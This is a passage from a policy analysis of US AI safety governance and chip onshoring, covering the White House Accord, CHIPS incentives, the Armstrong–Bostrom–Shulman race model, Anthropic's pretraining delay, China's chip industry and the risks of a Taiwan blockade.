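The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September, covers more risks than the framework. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it. They agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They also promised protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems.

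In early December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to put internal safety teams and outside auditors in place, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that board reviews are also due in January. The order is awkward because the auditors are due a month before the standards. Early auditors might help improve the standards, but they might also spend their first weeks checking each company against its own rules.

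The companies will hire their own assessors, as listed companies hire their own financial auditors. But the law requires financial audits, a public board inspects the audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The Accord is voluntary and has no such legal support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Missing a deadline would not in itself break the law, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

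Nvidia is the only signatory of the Accord that is mainly a chip company, and it owns no leading-edge fabs. TSMC, Intel and Samsung received most of the money for leading-edge fabs in the United States, but they made no promises under the Accord.

### Do the chip incentives carry any safety conditions?

No published condition on the CHIPS awards or the tariff deals concerns AI safety. Congress told the Commerce Department to favour projects that close gaps in the supply chain and secure chips for national security and the economy. President Biden's order implementing the CHIPS Act added aims including private investment and help for neglected regions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The published terms of the Taiwan deal cover investment, credit and tariffs.

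This is partly because chipmakers are the wrong companies to ask. TSMC does not train frontier models, and it can't see how a customer's processors will be used. A useful condition would have to ask for something a fab can deliver, such as production records for a chip registry, or a refusal to make AI processors for developers that reject safety rules. How officials could add one depends on the incentive:

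| Incentive | Whom a condition would bind | What it would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New CHIPS grants | Chipmakers that apply | New award terms that fit the Act's purposes, or an amendment by Congress |
| Signed CHIPS contracts | The 19 companies with awards | Each company's agreement |
| The 35 per cent tax credit | Anyone who builds a qualifying factory | A change to the tax law |
| Taiwan's duty-free quota | Taiwanese chipmakers | New terms with Taiwan, or a rule when the quota takes effect |
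| The data-centre exemption from the chip duty | Importers supplying the largest AI sites | A new presidential proclamation |

The data-centre exemption looks like the best place for a safety condition, although Congress did not create it. The exemption benefits the companies that train and run frontier models, and the president could limit it to sites that report their usage or admit inspectors. An importer would probably sue. The tariff law allows the president to adjust imports that threaten national security, and the importer could argue that testing an AI model has nothing to do with imports. A requirement to report where the chips are and who uses them would be easier to defend in court than a rule about what a model may do.

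Timing is the main obstacle to attaching new duties to grants. The last year of new money for manufacturing awards has ended, and companies with contracts have no reason to accept a new duty without something in return. Intel's renegotiation reduced its duties, since the government released it from its construction milestones in return for shares. A bill to extend the tax credit would give Congress a better opportunity to add duties, because chipmakers want the extension.

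Conditions also slow down awards. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could speed up awards by having officials judge applicants on fewer criteria, with some loss of accountability. A safety condition would add another criterion, and some companies have already delayed fabs while waiting for their awards.

### The government's own stake in AI chips

The United States owns a stake in Intel that it valued at $8.9 billion when it made the deal, and it collects a 25 per cent duty on the H200 accelerators that pass through the country on their way to China. Officials also present investment pledges as proof that their trade policy works. A strict safety rule could hurt the stake, the duty revenue and the pledges. If Washington limited the size of training runs, developers would need fewer chips, Intel's shares might fall and TSMC would have less reason to build quickly in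 Arizona.

The sums are small for a government that collects more than $5 trillion a year. A 10 per cent fall in Intel's share price would cost it about $0.9 billion on the original value of the stake. Selling $10 billion of H200s to China would bring in $2.5 billion:

$2.5 billion ÷ $5,000 billion = 0.05 per cent of annual revenue

Political credit is probably a stronger motive. The White House repeated its inflated figure for TSMC's investment after the company corrected it. Officials who defend a pledge so firmly may find it hard to support a rule that puts it at risk.

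The sales to China raise the problem most directly. The Commerce Department decides whether a Chinese buyer may have the chips, and the Treasury earns money only if the department approves the sale. Nobody has shown that the duty changed a licensing decision. But when the department approves a sale, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because it thought the risk was low or because it wanted the revenue. Those outsiders include the Chinese government, which the United States might one day ask to accept limits on AI.

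The Commerce Department also awards the CHIPS grants, runs the tariff investigations and signed the letter to Anthropic. The United States has combined such roles in one agency before. The Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore oil and regulated rig safety until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 led the Interior Department to break it up. Congress had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in the 1970s for a similar reason.

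Security agencies have a different interest, because they want to use the models themselves. On 5 June the president told them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The agencies also help decide which models need a review. Because they will depend on these models, they have good reason to look for weaknesses but less reason to delay them.

Ownership and bargaining power can help oversight too. A government that gives companies money, licences and tariff relief can also withhold them, and companies that want its goodwill may accept inspections that Congress would take years to require. The Accord is some evidence for this. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the president supported a rapid build-out of data centres on the day the companies accepted outside audits. Anthropic also made its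 June commitments while the government was holding back the company's models.

The government's bargaining power is a more promising tool for safety than its stake in Intel. Intel announced that the stake would be passive, with no board seat or special right to information, so the shares don't let officials see what Intel makes or for whom. Bargaining power isn't limited to safety, though, because a president who can demand safety tests in exchange for a favour can demand something else next time. The Center for American Progress worries about secret demands over what a model may say, and notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months before the Commerce Department acted.

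### Who could correct a mistake?

Officials could block a model that is safe enough, perhaps to punish its developer, or allow a dangerous one because stopping it would be expensive or embarrassing. Most American checks on officials work better against the first mistake than the second.

A court can strike down an agency's order but is much less likely to make an agency act, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Export controls are also hard to challenge because the 2018 law behind them exempts decisions made under it from the statute people normally use to sue federal agencies. A company therefore has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

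Free speech may offer one such argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In older cases about film censorship, the Supreme Court required prompt decisions and quick review by a judge. The letter Anthropic received gave no detailed reason, and there was no hearing beforehand.

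Congress is the only body that could correct both mistakes. It could require tests before release, and it could limit the president's power to withdraw a model. The Center for American Progress wants a law that allows temporary restrictions but requires the government to disclose them, lets courts review them and perhaps lets Congress overrule them. The Center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute.

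A president can veto such a law, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Hearings are quicker, and a majority in one house can hold them without the president's agreement. Several senators have already written to the administration for details of the framework. Congress could also move AI licensing out of the department that promotes chip investment. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't settle what the safety rules should be.

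President Trump has announced a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Its value as a check will depend on whether its members can publish their findings and keep their posts after disagreeing with him. A president can also dissolve a board that rests only on a presidential decision.

States can regulate developers directly. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. States can act when the federal government does too little, but they cannot reverse a federal export order. The administration has also tried to limit state regulation. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains that the Commerce Department was to list, by March 2026, "onerous" state laws for possible legal challenge. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states keep their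 powers unless Congress or the courts remove them.

Allies had no say in June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden loss of the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies worldwide. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable, but that gave it no right to keep using the model. Allies can do more about a model that Washington wrongly approves. The EU can keep it off the European market, and British testers can publish a warning if their agreement with the developer allows it. Allies would lose some of that ability if the secret framework stopped developers from giving them early access.

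No international body can overrule an American decision on AI. Belfield's proposed agency would come closest, because it could refuse to certify American rules. But the United States would first have to join, and a formal treaty would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

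## Does onshoring speed up the race to build more capable AI?

Onshoring could speed up AI development by increasing the world's supply of AI chips. That would leave less time to set up laws, inspections and treaties, which take years. Onshoring could also widen the American lead over China, which might make American developers more careful or China more determined to catch up. So far American fabs have had little effect on chip supply or on the lead, and US export controls have done much more than the fabs to push China toward self-sufficiency.

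### Do American fabs add to the world's chips?

The supply of AI chips was already growing fast before the first Arizona fab opened. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling roughly every nine months. Growth may have slowed further during that period, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, its next generation, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter.

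Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total compute, which includes chips sold in earlier years, has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Li gives a lower figure of 2.6 for the latest year in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 because newer chips do this work much better than their raw speed suggests.

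Better chips account for part of the growth in computing power, and extra factories for only some of the rest. For example, Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That was 65 per cent more chips than in the previous quarter but twice as much computing power, so the average chip had become about 21 per cent more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65). Arizona's fab runs an older process, so it adds less compute per wafer than a new one in Taiwan.

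Developers would almost certainly buy any extra accelerators. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. It is less clear whether an American fab adds to the world's total. If TSMC builds in Phoenix instead of Taiwan, the number of fabs stays the same, and the new one probably opens later and costs more. But if Taiwan runs short of land, electricity or engineers, the Phoenix fab could be one that TSMC would not otherwise have built.

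Subsidies and tariffs probably affect where TSMC builds more than how much it builds. Without them, it might have built much of its Arizona capacity elsewhere. Intel's and Samsung's American fabs are more likely to add to world supply, because subsidies help keep a second and third supplier in the business, but those fabs will add supply only if they find customers.

It is possible to work out how much onshoring could matter at most. Arizona should make 6 to 11 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2030, on the earlier estimates. Suppose that all of them are extra and that they become AI chips in the same proportion as TSMC's other wafers. At the high end, the world would have 100 units of output instead of 89, or 12 per cent more. With supply growing 2.5 times a year, the time it would normally take to grow by that much is:

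ln(1.12) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.12 years, or about six weeks

The Arizona fabs would bring the world to any given level of chip supply about six weeks sooner at the high end and less than four weeks sooner at the low end. If growth had slowed to 1.5 times a year by then, the high estimate would rise to a little over three months, because each percentage point of extra supply would take longer to match.

Onshoring does almost nothing to speed up AI development today because packaging still limits the supply of AI chips. New packaging plants could therefore speed it up more than new fabs would. If packaging is still the bottleneck when Amkor opens its Arizona plant in 2028, each accelerator finished there could add to the total supply.

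### Would the United States get further ahead?

Moving a fab to Arizona does not change who may buy its chips. The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 per cent, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. If world supply rose by 12 per cent and American data centres got all of it, the ratio would be about 8 to 1. Export controls do much more to maintain the gap than onshoring does, though domestic supply could help protect the US lead if a conflict over Taiwan stopped production there.

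A large lead in chips also produces a much smaller lead in models. At last year's growth rate of 2.6 times, a sevenfold gap in compute equals about two years of growth. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by renting chips abroad and training on the answers of American models. An extra six weeks of chip supply would therefore probably add less than six weeks to the American lead in models.

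### How a lead can make room for caution

Even a small change in the lead could matter if developers cut safety work when a rival gets close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

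A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, written Δ. The second team can overtake only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, with a safety level just below s − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can afford to be careful up to the point where these are equal:

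s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ ÷ e

If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution. Here are two races between two teams, both with an enmity of 0.5:

| | Secure lead | Narrow lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's capability | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rival's capability | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Lead (Δ) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Leader's safety level (Δ ÷ 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 90% |

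The leader is equally capable in both races. If it kept its safety level at 0.80 with the narrow lead, the rival could overtake with a safety level just under 0.75. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.75 to the rival, compared with 0.40 for letting the leader win (0.80 × 0.5), so it would overtake. Because the leader knows this, it lowers its own safety level first.

The formula also means that a larger lead makes the leader more careful only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion. For example, a policy might raise the secure lead by 10 per cent, from 0.40 to 0.44, but antagonise the rival and raise enmity by 20 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.6. The leader's safety level would then fall from 0.80 to 0.73. Reducing enmity is as effective as extending the lead at making the leader more careful, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

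More competitors usually make things worse. The paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With µ and enmity both at 1 and all capabilities public, the average chance of disaster is:

1 − 1 ÷ (number of teams + 1)

That comes to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The two-team figure falls to 42 per cent when enmity is 0.5.

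A country can therefore be far ahead of its rivals while its top company has only a small lead. If a second American company with a capability of 0.95 joins the race with the secure lead, the gap between first and second place shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05, even though China is as far behind as before. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They may be less hostile to each other than to Chinese developers, which would help, but an Arizona fab that serves all of them doesn't widen the gap between them.

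In the model, information can make disaster more likely. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with two teams would be 50 per cent instead of 67. A public registry of AI chips would show each country how close its rival was, and in the model that kind of knowledge leads the front-runner to cut corners. But the model leaves out agreements that both sides can check, which a registry would make easier. The paper itself warns that secrecy can hinder trust.

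The model assumes a race that ends once, with one winner. Real developers release new systems every few months and can lose customers over an unsafe one, so these percentages should not be read as forecasts. The model can still show the direction of each change's effect, provided that leaders actually use their lead for safety.

### Do real leaders spend their lead on safety?

The best recent test is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC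 News, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That is 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. In timing, at least, Anthropic has done what the model predicts a leader with some time to spare will do.

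The effect on AI progress looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is so far below six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and what its staff learn will go into the next model.

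The group expects more from another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Keeping this promise throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. All of these figures are medians from the group's own model of AI progress, and the ranges around them are very wide, but the comparison between them is probably more reliable than any one number.

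Outsiders also cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators almost the same access as its employees, so the evaluators may eventually be able to settle the question.

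Anthropic was also moving unusually fast before the delay. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as quickly on well-specified tasks as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks bring about as much progress as 12 weeks did in 2025. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader can do more to move other companies towards good practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race, and that its safety standards are too low to make up for that.

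People inside the companies seem to feel they have little room to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will give up some time for safety, but it is one case, and Anthropic had campaigned for a slower pace since September. A less cautious company might have used the same lead to get further ahead.

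### How many AI chips does China make?

China does not publish a reliable count of the AI chips it makes. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, would make no more than 200,000 that year. He was defending export controls, so he had a reason to choose a low figure, and output has probably grown since. Even so, Broadcom shipped four times that many TPUs in one quarter of 2026.

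Market share figures are easier to find. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend accelerators now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), although Huawei concedes that such statistics are hard to collect. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two firms to dominate chip sales for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* go further and predict a 90% share for Chinese accelerators.

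A rising market share is weak evidence of rising output. If Chinese and foreign firms each sold 500,000 accelerators, the Chinese share would be 50 per cent. If foreign sales then fell to 55,000, the Chinese share would rise to 90 per cent with no increase in Chinese sales.

Huawei's plans are a better sign of progress. The company expects its Ascend 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than it first planned, and intends to release new chips every year until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, but the company is looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Sales there would create a supply of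 accelerators that American licences do not control.

China's main weakness is memory. According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, no Chinese manufacturer makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume yet, and Huawei sells accelerators with own-brand HBM without naming the supplier. CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, has started mass production of a new generation of ordinary memory, which is a step towards HBM. Until CXMT can make HBM in volume, China could make many more processors without being able to turn them all into good accelerators.

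The Chinese government has spent heavily to close such gaps. It started its main chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the CHIPS Act, and set up a third phase with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024. That exceeds the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for manufacturing, but the two are hard to compare because the Chinese fund buys shares to make a profit. Local governments and state banks provide more support, but there is no reliable total for it.

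### Is China reacting to American fabs or to export controls?

Dates alone cannot separate the CHIPS Act's effect on China's drive for chip self-sufficiency from that of US export controls, because the Act became law in August 2022 and the first broad controls on selling AI chips to China followed in October. China's chip fund is older than both, so some of that drive would have happened anyway.

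Export controls stop a developer in Beijing from buying Nvidia's best accelerators, which gives it an immediate reason to buy Huawei's. TSMC's Arizona fab doesn't further limit what that developer can buy, because US rules already covered the same chips when TSMC made them in Taiwan. In Ma's earlier article on chip tariffs, Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, similarly expected the tariffs to have little direct effect on Chinese chipmakers because American pressure on them has come mainly through export controls.

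China's official responses fit this explanation. Beijing has answered the controls by funding its own industry and limiting mineral exports. It has responded to onshoring mostly with criticism, much of it about Taiwan. When the United States and Taiwan reached their trade deal in January 2026, the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office accused Washington of trying to hollow out the island's most competitive industries.

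China's drive for self-sufficiency no longer seems to depend on each new American rule. The United States relaxed its controls in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, yet in June Deng reported that Nvidia's retreat from China was speeding up. According to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain, so Beijing has good reason to want its own suppliers whatever Washington does next.

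Onshoring may still add to the pressure. The CHIPS Act's limits on recipients' business in China leave more of that market to Chinese firms. Chinese planners may also see a $265 billion campus in Arizona as a sign that the United States intends to separate its chip supply from Asia for good. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either, and export controls that stop sales outright make them hard to detect.

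### Does American dominance allow restraint or provoke rivals?

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. It says they have a substantial lead in compute because of their own innovations and export controls, and it calls on the United States to protect that lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if the United States did so, though it is also asking for rules that would slow its own work.

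The argument for restraint starts from the same lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China, enough to do safety work and stay ahead. Amodei also thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz, and he supports the three chip bills that Congress may add to the defence bill. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

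Lifland's main objection is that the American lead over China is too short. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, and a slowdown that outlasted the lead would leave China in front. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown for both countries. Barnett similarly concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

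Dominance can make that agreement harder to reach. A country that is losing a race, and believes its rival is holding it back, has reason to distrust any proposal that would preserve the gap. In the race model's terms, export controls increase the lead now but can raise enmity, and they encourage China to develop its own chip industry, which could shrink the lead later. Amodei's plan includes this tension, since he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls in place.

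The two positions overlap because Lifland's fallback plan also needs a US lead. If negotiations failed, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. A lead of 6 to 12 months is long enough for delays like Anthropic's and could provide time to negotiate, but it is too short to replace an agreement.

Rivalry over chips has not ruled out cooperation so far. In September 2026, while the subsidies, the chip duty and the export controls were all in force, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

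## Does leaving Taiwan remove a single point of failure or create another?

Taiwan is the most obvious single point of failure in the AI supply chain, because a blockade could cut off most of the world's new accelerators. The main security argument for onshoring is that a blockade of Taiwan wouldn't reach fabs in Arizona. But some analysts think the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips helps deter an attack. An American supply chain would also have its own weak points.

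### What would a year without Taiwan's chips cost?

Data centres would keep running existing AI systems on the accelerators they already have, but the world's stock of AI compute would largely stop growing. In the latest year, that stock grew to about 2.6 times its previous size. At that rate, a year without new chips would leave it at about 38 per cent of the level it would otherwise have reached (1 ÷ 2.6). The real shortfall would be somewhat smaller because China makes some accelerators without TSMC.

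The rest of the economy would suffer too. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated first-year losses for a blockade of Taiwan and for a war between the United States and China over the island:

| | Blockade | War |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| Output of smartphones and other advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
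| Output of cars and other goods that use older chips | −30% | −65% outside China |

Taiwan's 40 per cent loss of GDP in a war is an assumption based on other modern conflicts. The other GDP figures come from models of lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. For chips, Bloomberg Economics started with Taiwan's share of world capacity in 2024, which was 62 per cent for the most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent for less advanced ones. It then assumed that factories using those chips would cut output in proportion to the lost supply, because a carmaker can't finish a car that lacks one essential chip.

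That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Manufacturers with stockpiles would lose less, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15 per cent of world GDP. The estimates also assume each crisis lasts a year, although Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade would end much sooner than that. They exclude nuclear weapons and attacks on the American or Chinese homeland. Bloomberg Economics considers both scenarios unlikely for now and instead expects tension to rise further, which would cost about 0.2 per cent of world GDP.

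The 62 per cent figure is too low for AI accelerators, because the world total probably includes Samsung's and Intel's advanced fabs, which make few AI chips. A blockade that stopped TSMC's packaging would cut accelerator supply by closer to 90 per cent.

The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* cites an older estimate from the research firm Rhodium Group that a year-long blockade would cost about $1.6 trillion. Bloomberg Economics' estimate of 5.3 per cent is about $5.9 trillion. Rhodium's figure is a conservative estimate for industries that use Taiwan's chips, while Bloomberg's also covers the wider effects on trade and markets.

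Moving fabs would prevent only part of these losses. Missing chips account for most of the cost of a blockade, so fabs elsewhere would reduce that cost considerably. But in the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops and ports in Japan and South Korea lose capacity, and a fab in Phoenix would not prevent either.

A blockade could also shut down the fabs. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only a couple of weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates much of its electricity. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, and if the fabs had shut down, exports could take months to restart after it ended.

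Earthquakes happen far more often than blockades and have so far cost far less than a blockade would. TSMC put its losses from a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off the east coast in April 2024 at about NT$3 billion. A weaker one in January 2025 struck closer to its fabs in Tainan and cost it about NT$5.3 billion (US$160 million), well under 1 per cent of a quarter's revenue. TSMC has fabs in several cities, so a single earthquake is unlikely to stop them all, whereas a blockade would.

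Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters that found a supplier's failure hurts its customers most when its product is specialised and hard to replace. AI processors are an extreme case, since moving a design to Samsung or Intel would take a year or more even if those companies had idle fabs.

### Does dependence on Taiwan's chips prevent a war?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island because both China and the United States depend on its chips. In this view, that dependence deters China from attacking and would lead the United States to defend Taiwan. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) calls this "deterrence by entanglement" and concedes that it does not rule out conflict.

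The loss estimates give some support to the claim about China. A blockade would cost China 8.9 per cent of its GDP, nearly three times the American loss, so a government that cared mainly about growth would not start one.

Critics reply that Beijing cares more about Taiwan than about growth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent War?* argues that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. Bloomberg Economics also names a move towards independence as the most likely trigger for a war. If so, China's reliance on Taiwanese chips might discourage it from starting a war at a time of its own choosing but would matter much less in a crisis over independence.

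A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth, because the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 and the island has been a chip power for two decades at most. Chips therefore can't explain why the American commitment to Taiwan began, but they could still help sustain it now that defending the island would be much more dangerous than it was in the 1990s.

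An earlier attempt to use an export this way failed. "King Cotton" in Ketagalan Media's title refers to the Confederate states' belief in 1861 that Britain would have to support them because its mills ran on their cotton. Britain stayed neutral and bought more cotton from India and Egypt. It could switch suppliers within a few years. No buyer of advanced chips can do that yet, but onshoring would gradually give the United States that option.

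AI may also have made Taiwan's fabs a reason to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that if China took the island, it could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. China would lose chips too, but it has some accelerators of its own and already cannot legally buy the best ones. If this argument is right, fabs in Arizona make an attack less tempting, because the United States would keep part of its supply. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) allows that dependence on Taiwan's fabs gives rich countries a reason to protect the island and also gives great powers a reason to coerce it.

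Other critics fear that the silicon shield will make Washington too willing to defend Taiwan. One example is *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours fewer American military commitments. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) extends the objection to TSMC's investment in Arizona, which he fears will give Americans a larger economic interest in protecting Taiwan and help to pull them into a war with a nuclear power.

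The usual worry in Taiwan is the opposite, that American fabs will make Washington less willing to help. Either view could be right at different times. The Phoenix campus now depends on Taiwan for packaging, new processes and experienced engineers, so losing Taiwan would hurt it badly. If the campus could one day run without Taiwan, that reason to defend the island would disappear.

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) think American planners should pay more attention to ASML. If Chinese forces captured TSMC's fabs intact, they would still need parts and service for ASML's lithography machines. That dependence would remain a deterrent wherever TSMC built its next fabs, but it only makes the fabs less valuable to China. It does not address Beijing's political reasons for wanting Taiwan.

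### What Taiwan will let TSMC move

Taiwan's government welcomes TSMC's American investment but refuses to treat it as a relocation. Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested in autumn 2025 that Taiwan move half its chip supply chain to the United States in exchange for "some kind of security guarantee", and that Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun rejected this. In January 2026 Lutnick named a goal of 40 per cent. Focus Taiwan reported that Cheng said she had told the Americans "that's impossible", because the industry depends on suppliers and skills that Taiwan built over decades.

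She described the January trade deal as an "extension and expansion" of Taiwan's technology industry (Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026)). TSMC's plans so far support that description. The company runs 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and plans 13 more, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). If it builds all 13, plus the 12 facilities that the US Commerce Department counts in Arizona, Arizona will have 27 per cent of the total (12 ÷ 44). The plants differ in size, so this is only a rough guide to capacity. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin made the same point in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

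Taiwan's government also wants to keep the newest processes at home. Under its "N-2" principle, TSMC may take abroad only technology two generations behind the current best. TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards* (2025) quotes a deputy minister, Lin Faa-jeng, as saying that TSMC could, for example, export its 1.6-nanometre process only if it developed a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre one in Taiwan.

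How strict this rule is depends on how officials count generations. N2 is the newest process in volume production (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The first Arizona fab complies because it makes N4, part of the N5 family, which is two generations behind N2. The second fab will make N3, which is only one generation behind, so it would comply only if officials counted a process newer than N2 as the current best by the time the fab opened.

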